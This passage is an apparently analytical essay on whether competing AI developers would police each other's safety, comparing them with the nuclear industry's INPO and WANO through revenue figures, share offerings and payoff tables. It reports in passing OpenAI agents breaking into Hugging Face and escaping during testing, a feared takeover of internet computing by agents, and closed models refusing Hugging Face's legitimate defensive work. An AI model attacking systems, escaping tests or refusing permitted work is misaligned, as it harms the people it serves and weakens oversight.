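OpenAI imposed one of the largest visible costs on itself by halting the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had performed poorly in safety tests. Nobody required other developers to hold anything back, so they faced one less competing product while OpenAI withheld the model. Airbus was in a similar position when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, except that OpenAI still had older models to sell. How much business the delay sent to OpenAI's rivals is unknown.

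By then, executives at several developers had called for the industry to slow down together. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further and said his company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems, whatever the business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outside shareholders can't overrule him and his co-founders, who together control 50.1 percent of the votes. If Anthropic waits, it will gain less from OpenAI's delay than it could have. But Amodei did not announce that Anthropic was withholding any particular model.

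### Customers and revenue

Both companies' sales grew in the third quarter, from July to September, although customers had most of that quarter to react to the July disclosures. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from the prospectus it amended on 2 November. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, slightly above the figure in the earlier filing and 47 percent more than in the second quarter. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

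OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, so its figures are less certain. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was 70 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second. We can't fairly compare that with Anthropic's 47 percent, which is growth in total quarterly sales.

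OpenAI's revenue is in dispute. La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026) cites documents sent to investors that put annualized revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion below forecast. In September, Axios had reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The two figures differ by the same $20 billion, so the higher expectation may have come from the Axios report. If so, OpenAI may not have lost any sales.

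Growth this fast can hide a large loss. If the incidents had cost Anthropic a tenth of its third-quarter revenue, revenue would have grown by 63 percent without them rather than 47 percent, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference. A shortage of computing power can also hide lost customers, because a company with more demand than it can meet could lose some and still sell everything it can supply. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to serve its customers adequately without enough computing power, as KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports. The third quarter also ended before Anthropic reported the false tip and the visa applications, so that quarter's revenue can't show how customers responded to those reports.

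Still, the figures make a general move away from AI agents seem unlikely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies had doubled, driving the third-quarter growth, and he pointed to a recent partnership with the bank JPMorgan Chase. Companies have the most to lose from a rogue agent, yet they were buying more from the developer with the best-known incident. Brockman was promoting OpenAI before a share offering, so he had a strong incentive to emphasize good news.

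There is little sign that customers left OpenAI for Anthropic either. According to Brockman, OpenAI struggled in the first half of the year to win customers for its coding agent because Anthropic's Claude Code was so prominent. His account puts the hardest period before the Hugging Face break-in and the recovery after it, the opposite of what we would expect if the break-in had been driving customers away. Some may still have left, but the quality of the two companies' coding tools seems to have mattered more.

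### Share offerings and funding

According to La Región, OpenAI said it postponed its share offering because a listing would not have been prudent after several episodes of cyberattacks and deception by AI.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO despite its own incidents and an FTC subpoena. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier. It sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million and raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, up 17 percent on the offer price, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

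The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims. People had expected more, and the figure under discussion in early October was $2 trillion. Between early October and the offering, Anthropic reported the false tip and received its subpoena. But AI shares had also fallen for reasons unrelated to safety. Moran mentions concern about capital spending, weaker demand and investors' wish to see returns. At the first day's closing price, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, which made up half of the $500 billion shortfall.

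OpenAI found it harder to raise money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The lower valuation is still almost 50% above the roughly $850 billion at which investors valued the company in March.

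The dates don't fit well with reading these two results as the competitive effect, in which investors move from the developer that broke into Hugging Face to its rival. Investors had known about the break-in for two months when OpenAI set its September target, so the break-in alone can't explain why OpenAI later had to lower it. The new events of the autumn were the subpoena, the states' lawsuit, reports of disappointing revenue, and Anthropic's offering, which competed for some of the same money. Any of these might have put investors off, though Anthropic had received a subpoena too.

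The offering also changed what other companies stand to lose. At $83 a share, Google and Amazon each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $10 billion. That is more than the $7.5 billion net loss that made policing worthwhile in the worked example, although it doesn't subtract gains from any customers they might win. Alphabet and Microsoft, which build their own models, were among six technology companies that bought another $26 billion of shares privately. They bought after the incidents of the summer and autumn, and the purchases increased their exposure to any future incident at Anthropic.

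Anthropic is now less vulnerable to an accident elsewhere, at least in the short run. With the roughly $105 billion from the offering and the private sale, its cash and short-term investments are more than three times the $69.8 billion it must pay over the next twelve months for computing and other commitments. But its commitments total about $895 billion.

Share prices can't reliably show how investors judged the July disclosures. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did, but AI models are only one part of what they sell. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had been listed only since June, so there was little trading history for estimating how its shares normally move.

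If OpenAI has another accident, Anthropic's share price should show more clearly how the accident affects rivals, because Anthropic does little besides AI. At first, though, share sales by existing holders could move the price more than a rival's accident would. They can sell about 3.6 billion shares before the main 180-day restriction on sales ends, nearly four times as many as Anthropic sold in the offering.

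## How competition changes the incentive to police each other

A developer can fear its rivals' accidents and still decide that being more careful than they are would put it at too great a disadvantage. The second premise of the hostage argument is that accident losses outweigh what each developer gains by neglecting safety, or that a sanction can make neglect a net loss. That gain was small for nuclear utilities in 1979 because they didn't compete with each other for customers and could usually charge their own customers for precautions. AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors, and they have no joint body that can punish a member for neglecting safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in the autumn of 2026, but each decided alone.

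### What it cost a utility to help

In 1979, a utility usually had to let a state commission set its prices in return for a local monopoly. The commission added up what the utility reasonably spent on fuel, wages, maintenance and taxes, allowed it a return on the money invested in its plants, and set prices to bring in the total. A utility that spent an extra $10 million a year on training reactor operators could ask to raise its prices by about that much. Approval took time and commissions sometimes refused, but shareholders seldom bore the full cost of a precaution for long.

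In the worked example, the precaution costs a developer $0.5 billion a year and saves it $0.2 billion on its own accidents. If a commission let the developer recover four-fifths of the cost from customers, it would pay only $0.1 billion and would take the precaution without any pressure. But if it could also pass on four-fifths of its accident losses, the saving would fall to $0.04 billion and it would decline again. Regulated prices therefore reduced what utilities paid for precautions but did not guarantee that they would take them.

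Utilities also had little to lose by sharing know-how. The manufacturers owned the reactor designs, and a better way to train operators or maintain valves didn't win a utility customers. A Pennsylvania utility could lend an experienced engineer to inspect a plant in Illinois, and open its own plant to engineers from Illinois, without losing sales. Utilities did compete for investors and for factories deciding where to build, but this didn't require them to keep their safety methods secret.

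### When electricity markets opened

In the 1990s this arrangement began to end. Federal rules issued in 1996 required the owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power, and many states ended the local monopolies. Over the next decade or so, almost half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices, with no commission setting rates to cover their costs. Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety.

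The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared reactors that changed hands with those that stayed under price regulation, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands, and it improved on some measures. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the change was associated with a 10 percent rise in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

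Competition probably did little harm because a reactor owner earns money by keeping its plant running. A regulated utility might have charged its customers for a breakdown, but an owner facing competition lost sales, so it had more reason to maintain its equipment. It also couldn't win much business by being reckless, because electricity is the same whichever reactor it comes from, and most reactors already ran close to full power whenever they could.

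The same motive can tempt an owner to put off a repair that requires a shutdown. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The owner investigated and blamed its own focus on production. Ohio had opened its retail market the year before, but the leak had begun in the 1990s, so competition can't be the whole explanation. INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage.

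INPO kept all the operators as members, and nothing in the evidence suggests that competition ruined its work, but the evidence doesn't rule out some effect. INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups of reactors in Hausman's comparison, so comparing the groups wouldn't detect a drop in INPO's effectiveness across all reactors. It is also hard to judge the risk of a rare meltdown from everyday measures.

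### What an AI developer risks by going first

AI developers compete differently from nuclear operators, because their products vary in quality and the better one wins customers quickly. A business that uses a model over the internet can often switch to another within weeks, though moving a large system takes longer. Greg Brockman's account of OpenAI's recovery from Claude Code's early lead suggests that demand can shift substantially in a few months.

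The leading companies are also close together. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week safety test uses up half of a three-month lead. A utility that shut a reactor for six weeks lost some income but didn't fall behind anyone.

An inspector from a rival could also learn valuable secrets about how a developer trains its models. Staff take such knowledge with them when they change employers. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* notes that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic alarmed Washington, had previously worked at OpenAI. A developer that lends an engineer to a joint inspection team could lose that engineer to a rival they meet through the work.

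Falling behind can also cut off a developer's funding. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. A company spending more than it earns needs investors to keep funding it, and they may stop if its growth stalls. Trout expects managers of such companies to worry more about falling behind than about a rare catastrophe. In a syndicated report from September 2026, NDTV attributes the pace of new models partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's wish to sell shares. Anthropic's share offering in November has since given it much more freedom to wait, but its shareholders will still expect growth.

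Some executives also believe that the first company to build far more capable AI could decide humanity's future. Trout thinks we should assume they mean it. If a developer values winning at $1 trillion and thinks a precaution would lower its chance of winning by one percentage point, the precaution costs it $10 billion, twenty times the $0.5 billion in the example.

### The example with lost sales

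Milder competition is enough to change the worked example. Suppose a developer that takes the precaution alone also loses $0.4 billion a year in profit, because the precaution delays its products and rivals take some of its sales. Its yearly shortfall then rises from $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion. Suppose too that a developer that skips the precaution while the other four take it gains $0.4 billion from them. One developer's average yearly cost is then as follows.

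| | The other four take the precaution | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| This developer takes it | $1.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| This developer does not | $0.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

When all five developers behave alike, no sales move between them, so an agreement is still worth $0.3 billion a year to each. But competition over sales more than doubles the reward for breaking it. The developers therefore have as much reason as before to want a joint body, but that body would find it much harder to keep them to the agreement.

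To deter carelessness, the body now needs a sanction worth more than $0.7 billion a year, or more than $2.1 billion if its inspectors catch only one careless member in three. If each developer handed over a $1 billion deposit and lost it when found careless, a careless member would lose $0.33 billion on average at that detection rate. That was just enough to deter carelessness before the example included lost sales, but it is now less than half of what the body needs.

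### What could serve as a sanction

INPO itself could do little to a bad operator beyond embarrassing it. Rees describes private meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company's plants had scored. A chief executive with a poor rating had to sit through this in front of colleagues who wanted to keep him from damaging their industry, not to take his customers.

The embarrassment mattered because other organisations could act against a utility. Trout explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which is owned by the companies it insures, and that INPO's inspections now affect members' premiums. The NRC could take away a licence. Trout, citing Rees, adds that INPO once got a plant owner's top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. This appears to be the Peach Bottom case. If the account is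 right, INPO's influence over the board depended even more on the regulator than its own pressure on the directors suggests.

Embarrassment would work less well among AI developers, because a rival can profit from publicising a bad inspection. Expulsion would hurt a careless member only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. Developers that sell computing power to competitors could threaten the severe penalty of cutting them off, but the supplier would lose income, and the threat would have little force against Google, which has its own computers. Competitors who jointly refused to supply another company would also risk breaking antitrust law.

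In the summer of 2026, the heads of three AI developers each proposed independent testing of models before release and a single body that could restrict access to those it judged too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

| Proposer | Model for the body | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|
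| Amodei, Anthropic | The US agency that regulates aviation | The government can block a release |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers | Government oversight, with voluntary reviews at first |
| Altman, OpenAI | The international agency that inspects nuclear facilities | Control of access to models and markets |

Blocking a release has an advantage over a fine because it takes away the sales a developer hoped to win by hurrying, so the penalty grows with the temptation to hurry. Fines may not grow as fast. Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. This is a guess about two people, but it fits his view that they are racing for something they value more than money.

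All three plans give the government a role in enforcement, except perhaps in the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, so none would show that developers can police each other without help. The plans might also benefit their proposers. In The Next Web, critics predicted "regulatory capture", in which rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because startups lack the lawyers and security teams for a demanding certification process.

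### A weaker pledge and a staff letter

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for one company to promise restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

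The new rule makes sense for a company facing the losses in the table, since a clear leader can slow down without losing its place. But if every developer adopted it, only a company well ahead of the rest would pause, and with leads of a few months there might be no such company. Two evenly matched developers could each judge their own safeguards inadequate and still continue development.

Employees of the leading developers made the same point about competition five months later, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories wrote that society might need the option to buy time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and says OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed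 the statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a pause. They also disagreed about what those tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments that some of them published alongside the statement. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would voluntarily design a scheme before the government stepped in. Of these comments, his came closest to the INPO model.

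The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel unable to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they would police each other. Signing required little of the companies. The signatories wanted a pacing agreement, a way to control the speed of AI research, and nobody promised to let a competitor inspect anything.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the slowdown to begin. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those involved in the Hugging Face break-in could take over much of the internet's computing within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

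He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress can go, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could take without its competitors. The hostage argument needs cooperation for the second, which Amodei expected to let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. In the example, this cooperation lowers the cost of being careful from $2.3 billion a year to $1.3 billion.

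Amodei also urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, because similar, less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. A developer could accept this reasoning and fix its own systems without caring what its rivals did, so the argument does not depend on developers being mutual hostages.

His rivals mostly praised the essay. Yeni Şafak reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Hassabis thought the essay pointed in the right direction but needed work on the details, and he linked it to his own proposal for a standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities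 from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce some dangers, but it would help much less with a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Of the three, only Altman made a specific new commitment, and admitting evaluators is the step that requires no agreement between companies.

Mark Zuckerberg rejected the premise. According to NDTV, he argued that each developer should set its own pace because liability for the harm its models cause already gives it a strong incentive to prevent that harm. In the original example, a developer would take the precaution unprompted only if an accident would cost it more than $50 billion, or more than $90 billion if taking the precaution also lost it $0.4 billion in profit to competitors. Meta could pay that much, so Zuckerberg may be right about Meta if courts would impose such liability, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt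 before paying it all.

Others doubted Amodei's motives. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, accepted that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown would favor the leader, which gives rivals a reason to suspect any limit Amodei proposes, even if he is sincere.

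### What had changed by December

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

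Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued while Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. Protecting model parameters also keeps them from competitors, which Anthropic would want even if it had no interest in safety.

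Still, the delay was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without any assurance that others would follow. This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the table, in which nobody is careful alone. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to delay, because it had just completed its share offering and had been ahead that autumn. Under its February policy, we would expect it to delay when it has a lead.

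Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how much competition holds the company back. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. His company's wait is therefore between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone. Part of the gap may be caution about an untested rule, since Anthropic calls its own version an experiment.

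OpenAI answered within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system could become. By then, OpenAI had also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. Both companies had shown restraint without either imposing it on the other. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, which is very different from INPO-style self-regulation.

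### Whether safety wins customers

Competition might reward careful developers. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. He claims customers sometimes have a similar effect.

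Suppose he is right, and the careful developer in the example gains $0.4 billion a year in profit from new customers instead of losing it. Together with the $0.2 billion it saves on accidents, this more than covers the precaution's $0.5 billion cost, so the developer would take it whatever the others did. Any gain above $0.3 billion would be enough, and a joint body would not need to enforce the precaution.

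There is some evidence that safety can help a developer compete. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's attention to safety had helped it win large business customers, because many of its steps against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control. A bank choosing a model can notice those qualities in daily use.

Customers can't judge protection against rare disasters as easily, and Trout expects competing developers to neglect it. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of safety research in the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many experts wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that experts think catastrophic risks are more neglected. The evidence is indirect, since the experts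 were judging priorities rather than companies' spending.

Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from his own conversations, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic must stay near the front of the race to get others to follow its example, which pushes them to go faster too. Amodei admits that tension and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, so even by his account, the business it gains from customers doesn't always make up for the loss.

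OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales grew after their models' break-ins, which offers little support for the idea that customers punish dangerous failures, though it doesn't settle the question. If customers started to punish them, each company would have more reason to be careful but less reason to help prevent its rivals' accidents.

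## Developers outside any shared body

The third premise of the hostage argument is that one body could include every company able to cause a serious AI accident, but no existing body does. The nuclear industry formed bodies that include every operator, first in the United States and then worldwide. But nobody can hide a reactor, and an American utility can't run one without a federal licence and insurance. AI developers need no licence to train a model, and the leading Chinese developers belong to none of the main American safety groups.

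A developer outside the shared body can cause an accident that harms its members, and it can take their customers while they slow down to be careful.

### How INPO came to include every operator

Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since the institute began, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO had 27 members in 2007 and has since reported 22, which still include every licence holder.

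INPO always knew whom to recruit, because a reactor takes years to build and its owner needs the NRC's permission. Leaving would also have been expensive. If a member ignores INPO's findings, the institute's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend the member. INPO has never suspended anyone, but it says that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance and seriously affect its operations. The industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's reports for anything that might make a member uninsurable.

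The law does not require membership, and nuclear companies can stay out when these pressures are weak. Camacho (2026) found in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies developing new kinds of reactor in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that start-ups question any expense that doesn't directly add to their profits.

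These companies have at least as much to fear from someone else's accident as the utilities do, because most of them still need permits, investors and customers. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, warned them of "the risk to the entire industry" if they stayed out. As of April 2026, that shared risk had not persuaded most of them to join.

The comparison is a little unfair to them. Many have only designs on paper, so INPO has little to inspect, and it developed its methods for large conventional plants. Some were already talking to the institute. In July, TerraPower became the first developer of advanced reactors to join as a member, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports. Others may follow when they own working plants, but the reason would be insurance rather than fear of each other's accidents. Insurers consult INPO's standards when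 deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

### Peer review abroad

After Chernobyl, operators elsewhere decided they needed an international body like INPO. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Soviet and Western operators both joined, although the Cold War had not yet ended. Within two years, staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had visited plants in the West, and Western staff had visited every former Soviet plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

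WANO did its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. By the end of 2009 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once. It now has more than 125 members, with over 460 reactors, and some members' governments are hostile to each other. In 2011 its reviewers examined Iran's Bushehr plant before it started up. The Chernobyl plant remained a member when it switched from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre, a change described in Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*. Because WANO has several regional centres, an operator can change its inspectors without leaving the organisation.

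WANO is weaker than INPO because it has no single regulator or legal system behind it. INPO's ratings affect insurance premiums, and it can report a member's unresolved faults to the chief executives of all the other utilities. WANO can send its reviewers back, write special reports and, as a last resort, confront the operator's board.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO's members agreed to reviews every four years instead of six, and to sanctions for operators that did not comply. WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, wanted to go further. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) describes his proposal to lift WANO's duty of confidentiality when an operator failed to make progress on faults that reviewers had pointed out. A year later another senior figure, Vladimir Asmolov, called for WANO to publish its reviews. Stricker's successor, Jacques Regaldo, rejected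 the idea in a 2013 interview with the journalist Will Dalrymple, saying that people speak differently when they know others will read what they say.

Fukushima also showed that complete membership does not guarantee safety. The plant's owner belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff ran a plant, not on its design or location. WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO", though it admitted gaps in its work.

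WANO's wide membership was more useful after the accident. Six days later, WANO sent its members a report with recommendations, and within two months it had detailed replies from every other nuclear plant in the world. After the Hugging Face break-in, nobody could have asked every AI developer whether its tests had the same weakness and expected an answer.

### Who belongs to which AI group

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI has to a safety association of developers. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its announcements, which run into 2026, include no new members after Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

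To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that they pose serious risks, have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release, support outside research, and promise three years of funding. A careless developer could not join until it became more careful. But if a shared body is meant to protect its members from the worst performer, it has to include that performer. INPO, by contrast, kept badly run plants as members and gave them poor ratings.

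In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement, and it has since reported on how it shares details of threats and vulnerabilities. Exclusion can therefore also be dangerous because a developer outside the Forum may never receive a warning that would have helped it. The operators at Three Mile Island likewise received no effective warning about the similar failure at Davis-Besse.

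xAI is the main American developer outside the Forum, but its owner, SpaceX, signed the White House accord in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They will also aim to have independent board committees reviewing their compliance by the end of January. The accord therefore has something that the Forum lacks, but under it each company arranges its own audit, and none inspects another.

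Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they are modelling it on FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers join FINRA because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, not because they fear each other's scandals. An authority without government backing would have to persuade xAI and everyone else to join.

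Some of the companies that a shared body would need have formed groups of their own. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share security tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders, according to Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. According to Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance*, members take on no legally binding obligations, and the alliance opposes tighter regulation of open AI models.

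Much of this camp builds or uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Mistral, the leading French developer, belongs to another of Nvidia's groups, the Nemotron Coalition. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the coalition's first project would be a model that Nvidia and Mistral develop together and release openly. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI belong to both of Nvidia's groups.

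| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Founder of Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI, through SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and other leading Chinese developers | No | No | No |

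Chinese and American companies can belong to the same industry group when membership requires much less of them than letting a competitor's engineers inspect a model before release. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that new members, including China's Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada, had brought its membership above 300.

Recruiting more developers into a shared body would not solve the problem of open-weight models. A developer that runs its own model can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. An accident may then be the fault of an unknown user who could never have been a member of the body. The body can still oversee the publisher, but it has to inspect the model before release.

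### What an outsider costs the members

In the worked example, each of five developers is $0.3 billion a year better off when all five take the precaution than when none does. But the precaution might delay their products, and outsiders who skip it might take some of their business. If each member lost $0.3 billion a year in profit this way, the agreement would be worth nothing to it. If each lost $0.4 billion, each would be $0.1 billion a year worse off than if none of the five had taken the precaution.

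Penalties can't solve this problem, because the members would want to abolish the rule. Penalties work when the members want to keep a rule and need to stop one of them from breaking it.

One outsider with a 2 percent yearly risk of an accident also costs each member $0.3 billion a year on average (2 percent of $15 billion), but members bear this loss whether or not they are careful themselves, so it gives them no reason to abandon the precaution. With the outsider present, each member pays $1.6 billion a year if all five are careful and $1.9 billion if none is.

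This reasoning fails if the outsider is reckless enough. The example counts every accident as a new loss, but the first may destroy most of the public's faith in AI, leaving little for the next to damage. Suppose each member loses $15 billion in any year when at least one other developer has an accident, regardless of how many accidents there are. An outsider with a 50% chance of an accident each year would cause that loss in half of all years, whatever the members did. The other four members' precautions would be worth about $0.3 billion a year to each member instead of $0.6 billion. Adding the $0.2 billion a member saves on its own accidents gives $0.5 billion, which barely covers the cost of its own precautions.

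Members could also pay the outsider to be careful. Its precaution would save each of the five members $0.15 billion a year, or $0.75 billion in total. Together they could pay the $0.5 billion cost and still be $0.25 billion better off. Something like this happened after Chernobyl, when Western technical help to Eastern Bloc nuclear operators grew enormously.

Western utilities lost no customers by helping a Soviet plant, but an AI developer that gives its safety methods to an outsider may make the outsider's product more reliable and so more attractive to businesses both want to serve. The outsider may also demand payment for the sales it would lose by slowing down. Help is most likely to be worthwhile for methods that prevent disasters without improving the product, such as ways to keep a model from escaping during tests.

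### How far behind the outsiders are

How much business the members would lose depends on how good the outsiders' models are. If outsiders trail by nine months, members can spend six weeks on extra tests and still offer a better model. If outsiders trail by only one month, customers who want the best model may leave before the tests are finished.

The Hugging Face break-in is a small piece of evidence. Raj reports that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, to analyse more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agents and contain the attack. It had first tried closed American models, whose developers keep the parameters private, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

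This case shows that a precaution can send a customer to an outsider, and that a Chinese open-weight model could do demanding security work in July 2026. We can't judge from it how far GLM 5.2 trailed the best American models, because those models failed by refusing the work, not through lack of ability. The Decoder notes that the attacking models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, so Hugging Face may well have been using the weaker system.

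A model can trail the frontier and still cause an accident. The hacker who allegedly stole data from South Korean banks used DeepSeek's tools, which did not have to be the best in the world for that. The lag matters more because it limits how long precautions last. If a frontier developer finds that its model can help with a dangerous task and adds safeguards, they protect the public only until an open-weight model can do the same thing. That may be enough time to repair vulnerable software, for instance, but the members of a shared body can't extend it by inspecting only each other.

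### Whether harm crosses borders

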